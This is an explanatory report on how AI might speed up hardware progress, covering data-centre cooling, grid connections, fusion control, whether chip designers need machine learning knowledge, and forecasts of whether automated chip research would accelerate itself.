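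Engineers can also design a good controller without machine learning. Jadhav and Liu found their 27.8% saving using heat and flow equations and a standard optimisation method. A domain-restricted AI capable of physics and calculus could do the same.

Cooling is probably harder to call AI research than any other hardware work that adds compute. Luo and colleagues adapted a method from Google's data centres to cool a clinic and a shopping centre. Someone could just as easily develop a controller for a hospital and later install it in a data centre that trains AI.

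### Cooling at the chip

Air can't easily carry heat away from tightly packed accelerators, so many AI data centres pump liquid through cold plates, which are metal blocks with channels inside that sit on the chips. In a simple model,

chip temperature = coolant temperature + chip power × thermal resistance

If a 1,000-watt chip must stay below 80 °C and its cold plate has a thermal resistance of 0.04 °C per watt, the coolant can be no warmer than 40 °C. Halving the resistance would allow coolant at 60 °C, which a site could cool with outdoor air in almost any climate, without chillers. Alternatively, the coolant could stay at 40 °C and the chip could use 2,000 watts.

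Microfluidic cooling lowers thermal resistance by sending liquid through tiny channels cut into the back of the chip. Microsoft reported in September 2025 that, in laboratory tests, this removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates. The company used AI to identify a chip's hot spots and direct the coolant towards them. These chips are harder to manufacture because the channels must be deep enough to carry the liquid without weakening the silicon, and the package must not leak.

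AI could also control liquid cooling at a finer scale than a whole building. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a simulation for testing controllers that adjust valves for small groups of servers. *LC-Opt* sets out a plan to try such controllers on real hardware next, then have them make recommendations in a working data centre without carrying them out, and only then let a controller run part of the cooling.

Better chip cooling could raise compute even where PUE is already close to 1. Cooler transistors leak less current, and designers can put chips closer together, which shortens the connections between them. The ceiling on gains from lowering PUE doesn't include either benefit.

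### Grid connections and dispatch

New supply can add far more energy than better cooling can. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will train OpenAI's models, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, according to Gillett. A 1% gain from better cooling there would be worth 12 megawatts. If AI helped a site of that size connect to the grid six months sooner, and its chips were ready, the extra energy would equal 50 years of that 1% gain.

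Before connecting a large customer, a grid operator simulates how electricity would flow through the network, including after a line or power station fails. If a line would overload, the grid may need another one. AI could check applications, approximate the slow simulations and look for cheaper upgrades. In April 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced a project to use AI in connecting new power plants. Software can shorten this work, but projects may still have to wait for transformers and for planning permission for new lines.

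Dispatch is the continual choice of which power stations to run. The operator looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any power line. AI can help by forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, though operators already solve much of the problem with conventional optimisation.

Data centres could also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when it is busy. Suppose a line has room for a new 200 MW site except during 50 hours a year, when it can supply only 100 MW. By halving its use in those hours, the site would lose about 0.3% of its annual energy and might avoid waiting years for a new line. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. Such software needs more information about the computers' work than a cooling controller does, because it has to know which jobs can wait. The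 jobs' owners can provide this information with a simple label on each job.

### Fusion power

Fusion would add new supply, but not soon. A tokamak, a common type of fusion machine, uses magnets to hold a ring of plasma (electrically charged gas) at more than 100 million °C. The plasma moves and changes shape within thousandths of a second. If it touches the wall, it cools and may damage the machine.

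In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator to control a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read magnetic sensors and adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second to hold the plasma in a chosen shape. In 2024 a team led by Princeton researchers used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

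These were real experiments, but neither machine generates electricity. A power station would also need walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make tritium, one of its fuels. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2024 that it planned to open a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Gillett cites a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute that AI could use 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate. The Virginia plant would supply 0.4% of that.

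## Does designing an AI chip require knowing machine learning?

A cooling controller doesn't need information about what the computers are doing, and AlphaChip can place a chip's components without information about what they are for. The architect who decides how much arithmetic hardware and memory an accelerator gets needs to know something about its workload, because a chip that suits one program can run another slowly. But a description of the workload may be enough, and it can contain far less information than a machine learning textbook.

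### From materials to number formats

The lowest layers of a chip depend on nothing in the workload. A copper wire has the same resistance whether it carries part of a language model or part of a tax return. Someone improving a multiplier needs to know only which numbers go in and which should come out. Higher up, the choices start to depend on the program:

| Design choice | What the designer must know about the workload |
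|---|---|
| Materials and transistors | Nothing |
| Layout | Nothing beyond the netlist |
| Memory bandwidth (data delivered per second) relative to arithmetic | How many operations the program does with each byte it loads |
| On-chip storage | How much data the program reuses, and how soon |
| Links between chips | How often the chips exchange messages, and how large the messages are |
| Number formats | How much rounding error the program can tolerate |

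Number formats have the largest effect. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. A neural network can work well with very coarse numbers, unlike a program that predicts satellite orbits. A designer also has to divide the bits between range and precision. One common 16-bit format stops at 65,504, while another, BF16, reaches about 3 × 10³⁸ but keeps fewer digits. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that such formats made training faster and more stable, but that keeping training stable with 4-bit numbers remains difficult.

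### Operations per byte

The balance between memory and arithmetic is easier to calculate. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) defines the two quantities that a designer has to compare:

arithmetic intensity = operations in the program / bytes it loads from memory

machine balance = peak operations per second / bytes per second from memory

If the program's intensity is below the machine's balance, the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, roughly like Nvidia's H100. Its balance is

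(1,000 × 10¹²) / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 299 operations per byte

When a language model writes text for one user, the chip does about one operation per byte of parameters. For each new token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes.

If the model has 30 billion parameters, the chip must load 60 gigabytes for every token. Loading takes 17.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.06. The chip generates about 56 tokens a second and uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double its speed, while twice as many arithmetic circuits would barely help.

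Operators can raise the intensity by serving many users at once, because the chip can load each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 300 users, this example would be almost exactly balanced if the chip had to load only the parameters. But each user also has a key-value cache, a store of data about the conversation so far, which the chip has to load separately. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates that, with separate caches, two research models stay at least a factor of 5 away from the balance of two Nvidia GPUs, however many users they serve.

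Training is very different, because the chip processes many tokens together. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, loading both matrices and storing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. For matrices with 3,000 rows, that is 1,000, so extra arithmetic circuits would be worth having.

*GQLA* (2026) gives a balance of about 295 for Nvidia's H800 and 31 for its H20-3e, which has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. The H20-3e would therefore be much slower at training but should write text for a single user faster than the H800.

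### Learning the workload from a trace

A designer could find all this out without knowing what the program is. A trace is a record of what a program did as it ran, including its calculations, the memory addresses it read and wrote, and the messages it sent between chips. Suppose an engineer who has never heard of a language model receives a trace of one writing text. The engineer could work through it like this:

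1. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives about one, so the program needs memory bandwidth much more than arithmetic.

2. The program reads the same 60 gigabytes in every cycle and never changes them. These are the model's parameters, but the engineer only has to notice that this memory must be quick to read and can be slow to write.

3. A second region grows by the same amount in every cycle, and the program keeps rereading it. This is the key-value cache, and it needs memory that can survive constant writing.

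4. If the program runs on several chips, they exchange small messages very often. The delay before each message arrives therefore matters more than how much data the link can carry.

Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), reach similar conclusions from a detailed knowledge of language models. Their paper, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recommends research on memory bandwidth, memory capacity and faster messages rather than more arithmetic. One proposal is to stack flash memory the way high-bandwidth memory is stacked beside today's accelerators. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48, but flash wears out when a program writes to it too often. They would therefore use it for parameters and keep the key-value cache elsewhere, as steps 2 and 3 also suggest.

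AI agents have already designed accelerators for programs by studying how those programs run. In *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026), agents started with two large scientific programs, one for simulating molecules and one for quantum chemistry. They ran each program, found the functions that took the most time, and turned those functions into circuits without human help. They chose number formats by removing bits as long as the results still passed a correctness check.

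The agents tried 3,216 design variants, of which 1,036 got through the design software. Their fastest circuit for one function took 7.85 milliseconds and used slightly more energy per run than a small Nvidia GPU, which took 2.1 milliseconds. The method works, but it didn't beat a good existing chip. The agents had the programs' source code, which is much more informative than a trace. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model.

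A trace has two weaknesses as a substitute for machine learning knowledge. It records what a program did with high-precision numbers, so it can't show whether lower-precision numbers would have given equally good answers. To find out, somebody has to supply a test of the model's output, as Nallathambi and colleagues did for their scientific programs. A trace can also reveal too much, because a complete trace of a training run contains every step of the training method. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing only totals, such as the sizes of the matrices and the time spent on each.

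### AutoTuring's named and anonymous designs

*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment that tested how much an agent's understanding of hardware helps it design an accelerator. The researchers built a system called AutoTuring and gave the same agent the same design problem in two forms.

In the named version, the agent could adjust 15 labeled features of a GPU, such as the number of processing cores and the size and speed of its caches (small, fast memories on the chip). In the anonymous version, the same features appeared as x₀ to x₁₄, each with a value between 0 and 1. The simulator gave the same measurements in both versions, but without their names in the anonymous one. If the agent did equally well either way, it was probably just searching for good numbers.

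The agent had to minimise the time for nine matrix multiplications, ranging from 1 to 908 operations per byte. It started from Nvidia's A100, a 2020 accelerator, and had to stay within that chip's area of 701 square millimetres. The researchers assumed a newer manufacturing process that would shrink the A100's design to 515 square millimetres, which left the agent spare room. They fixed the memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes a second.

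In each of 12 turns, the agent wrote or improved a search program and could test up to 300 designs in the simulator. Some runs added a critic, a second agent that reviewed the results after each turn and suggested what to try next. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. The times below are totals for the nine multiplications, in microseconds, so lower is better:

| Version | Runs | Best design | Average of each run's best | Designs tested per run |
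|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, no critic | 6 | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named, with critic | 6 | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous, with critic | 6 | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous, no critic | 5 | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |
| Simulated H200 | – | 750.1 | – | – |
| Simulated A100 | – | 910.3 | – | – |

Without a critic, knowing the names made the average result 12.3% faster and cut the number of designs tested by 70%. The best named design was 5.4% faster than the simulated H200, a 2023 accelerator, while the best anonymous design only matched the H200.

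The critic helped the anonymous agent and slightly hurt the named one. It closed 77% of the anonymous agent's gap to the named agent working alone when comparing their best designs, but only 39% when comparing their averages. Sharan and colleagues' conclusion that the critic recovered most of the anonymous agent's disadvantage therefore holds only for the best designs. They also conclude that knowledge and criticism can partly replace each other, since both help an agent decide where to look next.

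The named agent's notes suggest that it was reasoning about hardware, while the anonymous agent's notes are mostly about moving coordinates up and down. The named agent divided the nine tasks into those limited by bandwidth and those limited by arithmetic, and devoted chip area to both. It once decided that the caches were too large and shrank them to make room for more cores. One task then slowed from 416 to 455 microseconds, and the agent concluded that it had been wrong. It also rejected the critic's advice to raise the memory bandwidth, because it had read the simulator's code and found that the value was fixed.

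Sharan and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They ran each version only five or six times, and all the results come from one simulator. Many different designs scored almost equally well, so the problem may have been too easy to show the full value of hardware knowledge. Beating the simulated H200 also means little for a real product, because the agent tailored its designs to nine tasks and the H200 has to run everything. The agent's largest improvement came from enlarging the units that multiply matrices, which took no extra area in the simulator but might in a real chip.

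The experiment withheld knowledge of hardware, but a domain-restricted engineering AI would lack knowledge of machine learning instead. It would still have learned what a cache is, so it would resemble the named agent more than the anonymous one. However, the named agent ran on a general model whose training had covered machine learning, and one of its tasks was labeled "gemv_decode", which hints at text generation. A better test would name the hardware, describe the tasks only by their matrix sizes, and use a model whose training data excluded machine learning.

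The experiment also didn't let the agent change the number format, the memory bandwidth or the links between chips, which are among the choices that depend most on the workload. People chose the tasks too, taking nine from a record of 154 matrix multiplications on a real H200. The anonymous agent could manage without knowing what it was designing only because someone else had already decided what a good design should do.

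### Graphics chips and the 2012 breakthrough

Goldie's example, the graphics processor, is the best historical evidence that chip designers can advance AI without aiming to. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to recognise objects in photographs, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network won a major competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and set off the modern boom in deep learning. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards that people bought to play video games.

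Most of the ideas behind the network were decades old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the main thing holding neural networks back was a lack of suitable hardware. Ordinary processors handled a few complicated instructions at a time, while neural networks needed a huge number of simple ones at once, as did video games. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) adds that the games market drove down the price of graphics chips (GPUs), which could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and that a year later another project did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

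Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that even the company's next generation of chips, released in 2012, "wasn't designed to do deep learning".

People who understood neural networks began building special chips for them in the late 1980s. Hooker describes several as promising but short-lived, because custom silicon was expensive and there weren't enough customers to pay for improvements. Understanding the workload helped these designers less than a large market helped the makers of game hardware.

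The precedent has limits. Graphics and neural networks happen to need similar arithmetic, and Hooker calls this a lottery because an idea can succeed by suiting the available hardware. The chip designers could also ignore neural networks partly because machine learning researchers did much of the work of fitting their networks to the chips. Each GTX 580 had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split their network between two cards and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. They also wrote their own fast code for the cards.

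### The case for designing models and chips together

Many researchers think this division of labour now wastes too much. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, a research agenda by engineers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, call for a 1,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI within ten years. They divide it into three parts:

10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000

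They are highly confident of a 100-fold gain in five years and moderately confident of the rest in six to ten.

Their central argument is that moving data now uses far more energy than calculating with it, and that neither chip designers nor model designers can fix this alone. A chip designer can put memory closer to the arithmetic, but the gain depends on whether the model can keep most of its work local. Removing unnecessary calculations from a model saves time only if the chip can skip them. In an example Hooker gives from 2020, researchers knew how to delete scattered, unimportant parameters from a network, but existing chips couldn't take advantage of the gaps. Chen and colleagues report that real AI systems often use only 5–20% of their hardware's capacity, and they want to raise that to at least 60%.

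The time it takes to develop a chip strengthens their case. Hooker says that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and pays off only if people use it for more than three. A designer therefore has to guess what models will look like in about five years, which a trace of today's models can't show. Ma and Patterson describe how the chip companies Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with fast memory to avoid using slower external memory. This was plausible when the companies began a decade ago, but language models outgrew the space, and both had to add external memory.

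That example also weakens the case, because these companies were designing for AI and still guessed wrong. It is unclear how models will change next. According to Ma and Patterson, most recent trends in language models call for more memory, but diffusion models, which refine a whole block of output at once, mainly need more arithmetic. Knowing machine learning should improve the guess, but people could make the guess themselves and give the chip designer a list of expected tasks.

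The 1,000-fold gain is also a goal, and the estimates given for it are rough. Chen and colleagues don't derive the three factors, and they measure efficiency as "intelligence per joule", which has no agreed unit. If their figures are right, silicon and systems could still provide a 100-fold gain with unchanged algorithms. The actual gain would probably be lower, since they argue that hardware gains depend on models changing to suit the hardware.

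### Which gains survive without machine learning knowledge

Nvidia's own record gives a better idea of the proportions. In Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a set of slides, the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running AI models rises about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Dally's factors multiply to 4,800, and each needs a different amount of information:

| Source of the gain | Factor | What the designer would need |
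|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing process | 3 | Nothing about the workload |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | 2 | Nothing about the workload |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | A trace |
| Shorter number formats | 32 | A test of how well models work with coarser numbers |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Models with zeros in the right places |

A designer who knew nothing about the workload could have achieved a 6-fold gain, and a trace of the workload would have raised that to 75-fold. In the oldest of these chips, fetching and preparing an instruction used about 20 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition it carried out. A later instruction does 128 operations for the same overhead, so the overhead uses only about a quarter as much energy as the arithmetic. To think of this, an engineer would only need to know that the program spends nearly all its time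 multiplying matrices.

The other 64-fold gain requires someone to run AI models and report how well they work. For a finished model, the report could be one number, such as the loss on a test text, which the chip designer could lower without knowing what it meant. New formats for training are harder to test this way, because every trial requires a training run, and people may have to change the training method to keep training stable. Skipping zeros takes even more machine learning work. Nvidia's circuits for this work only if half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so developers have to prepare their models for the chip.

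These figures exaggerate the importance of number formats, because they count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one and measure peak speed, not useful work. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI hardware at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic rose 36% a year, excluding gains from special formats or matrix circuits, which is a factor of 40 over 12 years. Engineers often designed those chips with AI customers in mind, but the trend suggests that general improvements can add up to much more than a 6-fold gain.

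Supplying a benchmark is a normal part of chip design. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve a general-purpose processor, and people supplied the specification, the tests and a standard set of programs to measure its speed. An AI company that wanted a better accelerator could likewise give an engineering AI a list of matrix sizes and a program that returns a score. The engineering AI wouldn't need to know machine learning, because the company would already have that knowledge.

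## Would automated hardware research feed on itself?

An engineering AI that designs a better accelerator could later run on it. The same budget would then pay for more copies of the AI, which could work on the next accelerator. A weak version of this loop is decades old. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan et al., 2026) points out that better chips already power better chip design tools. But people did nearly all the research in that older loop, and faster chips don't increase the number of engineers.

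If AI did the research, every improvement in chips would enlarge the workforce. Progress would speed up only if the extra workers more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Chan et al. list computer hardware among the fields where keeping progress at the same rate has required much more labour.

### How forecasters treat hardware research

Several groups forecast AI progress mainly from the growth of effective compute, but they treat hardware research differently. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models its automation as gradual. The report divides the thinking involved into many tasks, and AI takes over a task once developers have trained a capable enough system and have enough compute to replace everyone doing that task. Better chips help with both, because they allow larger training runs and more copies of the finished AI. Improved designs have no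 effect until factories have made the chips, so the report counts each year's new chips separately from the existing stock.

Davidson guesses that, in a boom, the people and equipment devoted to hardware research could grow 17% a year, while effective compute grows about 100%. Equipment accounts for 30% of the research effort and thinking for the other 70%. If AI can do a quarter of the thinking, it adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100% = 17.5% a year to the growth of that effort, slightly more than the 17% from people and equipment.

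*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, treats hardware research as an investment. An imaginary planner divides economic output among consumption, chips, factories and research. As AI automates ordinary jobs, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output pays for chip research. The model also limits how efficient hardware can become and makes it costly to expand production quickly.

Forethought assumes that AI has taken over all the thinking at chip companies and asks what would happen next. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out AI's work on hardware. It is meant to forecast how AI speeds up AI software research, which supplies most of the progress in most of its simulations. Cunningham and colleagues would like to add a separate hardware sector to their model.

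Only Davidson and Forethought directly estimate whether automated chip research would feed on itself, and their numbers are rough. With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted that AI able to do virtually all human thinking would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures forecasters report that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected.

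### The condition for acceleration

Davidson's test depends on a number called r. When the total amount of hardware research ever done doubles, operations per dollar double r times:

operations per dollar ∝ (total research)^r

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total. The next doubling needs twice as much work. If r is 2, chips are now four times as good, so the same budget runs 4,000 AI researchers, and they finish in six months. If r is 0.5, the budget runs only 1,414, and they need about 17 months. This assumes the new chips replace all the old ones as soon as the first doubling is complete.

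In general, the research done each year is proportional to the number of AI researchers, which is proportional to operations per dollar. Dividing by the total gives its growth rate:

growth rate of total research ∝ (total research)^(r − 1)

As research accumulates, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of operations per dollar by the growth rate of total semiconductor research, measured in inflation-adjusted spending. These rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 28% means growth of 32% over a year.

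| Period | Growth in operations per dollar | Growth in total research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2 as the current value. But AI can supply only the thinking, and hardware research also needs furnaces, test wafers and microscopes. If thinking makes up a share a of the input, Davidson's formula for a year's research is

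research per year = equipment^(1 − a) × thinking^a

With a fixed amount of equipment, doubling the thinking now multiplies research by 2^a instead of 2. The condition for acceleration becomes

a × r > 1

With r at about 5, a has to be above 0.2 for the loop to pass the test. Davidson estimates a at 0.7, based on how research spending in general divides between wages and equipment, which makes a × r about 3.6. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes 0.6, which makes it 3. Both results are well above the required 1.

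The estimate of r is less certain than it appears in the table. It assumes that all improvements in operations per dollar come from semiconductor research, though chipmakers also rely on materials science and electronics. Davidson puts spending on semiconductor research at about $80 billion a year, and on all computing and electronics research at about $400 billion. Counting the wider field could change the growth rates and therefore r. The value of r also seems to have fallen since 2008.

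When teams duplicate each other's work, doubling the number of researchers adds less than double the useful research. The historical data already include this loss, because past teams duplicated work too. The data would understate it only for a workforce so large that it wasted a much bigger share of its effort than human researchers did.

### When thinking can't replace experiments

The formula for a year's research assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If a = 0.6, a thousand times as much thinking would get 1,000^0.6 = 63 times as much research out of the same laboratories. A million times as much would get about 4,000 times, and the formula sets no upper limit.

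Suppose instead that every idea needs one test wafer, and that a laboratory can process 100 wafers a week. Once its researchers have 100 ideas a week, additional ideas of the same quality just wait to be tested. Thinking and equipment are then strict complements, meaning that more of one is useless without more of the other. The loop doesn't accelerate, however large r is, because total research grows by the same amount every year and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

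Economists use a formula that covers the cases in between:

research per year = [(1 − a) × equipment^ρ + a × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0 this becomes Davidson's formula. The further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of equipment matters, and research approaches a ceiling however much thinking there is. With a at 0.6 and equipment fixed, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of the starting speed:

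| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | None |
| −0.2 | 20 | 98 |
| −0.4 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Strict complements | 1 | 1 |

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for chip research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of about −0.4 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and a range of −1.2 to −0.15 across economic studies. If −0.4 also applied to chip research, AI could make that research almost ten times as fast. But progress would slow again near that ceiling unless somebody built more laboratories.

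Forethought argues that such estimates exaggerate the problem for software research, where compute takes the place of laboratory equipment. The studies mostly measure the short-run effect of adding workers, not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster, or of a business having time to reorganise around a large supply of labour. They also cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, so they provide little evidence about a thousandfold change.

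These replies also apply to hardware, but another of Forethought's arguments applies only in part: when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on its existing chips. Chip design benefits in a similar way, because engineers test most RTL code and layouts in simulation, and faster chips run more simulations. But faster chips don't make a furnace heat a sample any faster, so the loop should be strongest in architecture and circuit design and weakest in materials. A domain-restricted AI that knew only physics and chemistry would be working in the area where physical experiments limit it most.

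### Research that can't happen all at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) describes a problem that buying more equipment wouldn't solve. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, make and then test improvements, probably several times over.

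Models like Davidson's assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. Trammell argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work together. "Parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raises the limit by helping people or AI systems divide up research and combine the results.

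The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, Davidson's condition still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves just fast enough for steady growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, a high r is necessary but not sufficient for the loop to take off.

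Trammell writes mainly about AI research, and hardware seems more exposed to the problem. OpenAI needed up to eight months after tape-out to get working samples of Jalapeño. A team that must learn from finished chips before designing the next ones could fit only three eight-month waits into two years, even with a million AI engineers. It could try many designs in each round, but it couldn't use the results of one round to plan another already under way.

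The best reply is that a good enough simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, which Trammell accepts. AI agents already explore thousands of circuit variants in simulation, but companies still need to test real chips because some designs pass simulation and later fail. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share their experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit on that number.

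Individual AI researchers could also become more capable instead of more numerous, and choose better experiments, which would help even when the number of rounds is fixed. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Until someone runs such a test on chip design, a confident forecast in either direction goes beyond the evidence. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main constraint on physical technology.

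### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at very roughly 65%. They start with an r of about 5 and multiply it by the 60% share for thinking, which gives 3. They then double this to 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies. They cut it to about 4 because discoveries are getting harder to make, and lower it further, without giving a figure, because some experts think chips are approaching fundamental limits.

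The 65% is a judgement informed by these numbers, not calculated from them. It assumes that AI has already automated all the thinking and that nobody slows the process, for example through regulation. The same researchers give about 50% for software alone and 80% for building more factories and chips, where robots could make more robots.

How far the loop could go is a separate matter. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million. The estimate uses Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At ordinary temperatures, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an operation erases 10 bits, then

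maximum efficiency = (3 × 10²⁰) / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Current chips perform around 10¹³ operations per joule, so if each operation erases 10 bits, Landauer's limit leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 3 million. That assumption is optimistic, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier needs 64 small circuits just to multiply the individual bits, before it adds up the results. If each operation erased 100 bits, the room for improvement would shrink tenfold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

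Most of this room for improvement lies outside the current way of making chips, which Epoch AI estimates could become only about 200 times as efficient. The limit affects how long progress can accelerate as well as how good chips can get, because r has to fall to zero as a technology reaches its limit. Davidson assumes that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement. Starting from Forethought's value of 4, r would drop below 1, and progress would stop accelerating, once chips were about 53 times as good if the limit were 200-fold, or about 30,000 times as good if it were a million-fold. The size of any hardware explosion therefore depends on whether AI could invent a new kind of chip, which would probably require research in basic physics and materials, the slowest kind.

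### Why software has moved faster

Software has improved faster than hardware, even though doubling research effort seems to achieve much more in hardware, where r is about 5, than in software, where Davidson and colleagues put it between 0.5 and 2. One reason is that effort has grown faster in software. Total hardware research grew about 5% a year in Davidson's recent data, while annual effort in computer vision, a branch of AI, grew about 20%. People also invest quickly in software because they can use the results immediately.

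GPU operations per dollar rose about 32% a year between 2006 and 2022. Epoch AI reports a similar rise of 36% a year in the speed of AI hardware at 16-bit arithmetic, though that figure doesn't adjust for price. Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improved about threefold a year, so better algorithms have added far more each year than cheaper operations.

The gap looks wider when measured by what people pay to use AI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If operations per dollar are still improving at the older rate, they account for only about a ninth of that fall on a logarithmic scale, and other changes must account for the remaining factor of nearly 10. Smaller and better-trained models probably explain much of that remainder, and price competition may too.

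Cotra and Denain found a sudden acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Operations per dollar improve too gradually to explain the acceleration, but larger training runs could explain part of it.

Hardware might not stay slower if AI did the research. The historical rates reflect how many people worked on each problem, and automation could make the hardware workforce far larger. But those rates suggest that software will be ahead when that happens.

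### The loop without software

A restriction on machine learning knowledge would take the engineering AI out of the software loop. In Forethought's framework, this has little effect on the condition for acceleration. The r values of two loops running together add up, so removing software subtracts only about 1 from a total of about 5. The estimated chance of acceleration falls from 75% for both loops to 65% for chips alone. The room for improvement falls much further, from about 18 orders of magnitude to 6.

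The value of 4 for hardware also assumes that developers retrain the AI as chips improve. If they only ran more copies of the same restricted system, Forethought's doubling of r for more capable models would no longer apply, and r would be about 2, which is still above 1. Retraining on a limited set of subjects would give a value between 2 and 4.

The larger change is in timing, because a hardware loop has to wait for each new generation of chips. Suppose a generation takes two years, and AI takes over research at a pace that makes the first new generation 1.75 times as good, which matches the recent trend for GPUs. If the budget stays the same and each generation completely replaces the last, chips improve as follows, compared with the starting point. Here r already allows for the share of thinking:

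| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 36 | 399 |

An accelerating loop is hard to tell from steady progress after four years, but the difference is enormous after eight. The last figure is too high for current technology, since it exceeds the 200-fold limit and r would have fallen well before then. Old chips would also stay in use, which would slow growth in every column. Growth could be faster, however, if AI shortened each generation or started with a workforce much larger than today's.

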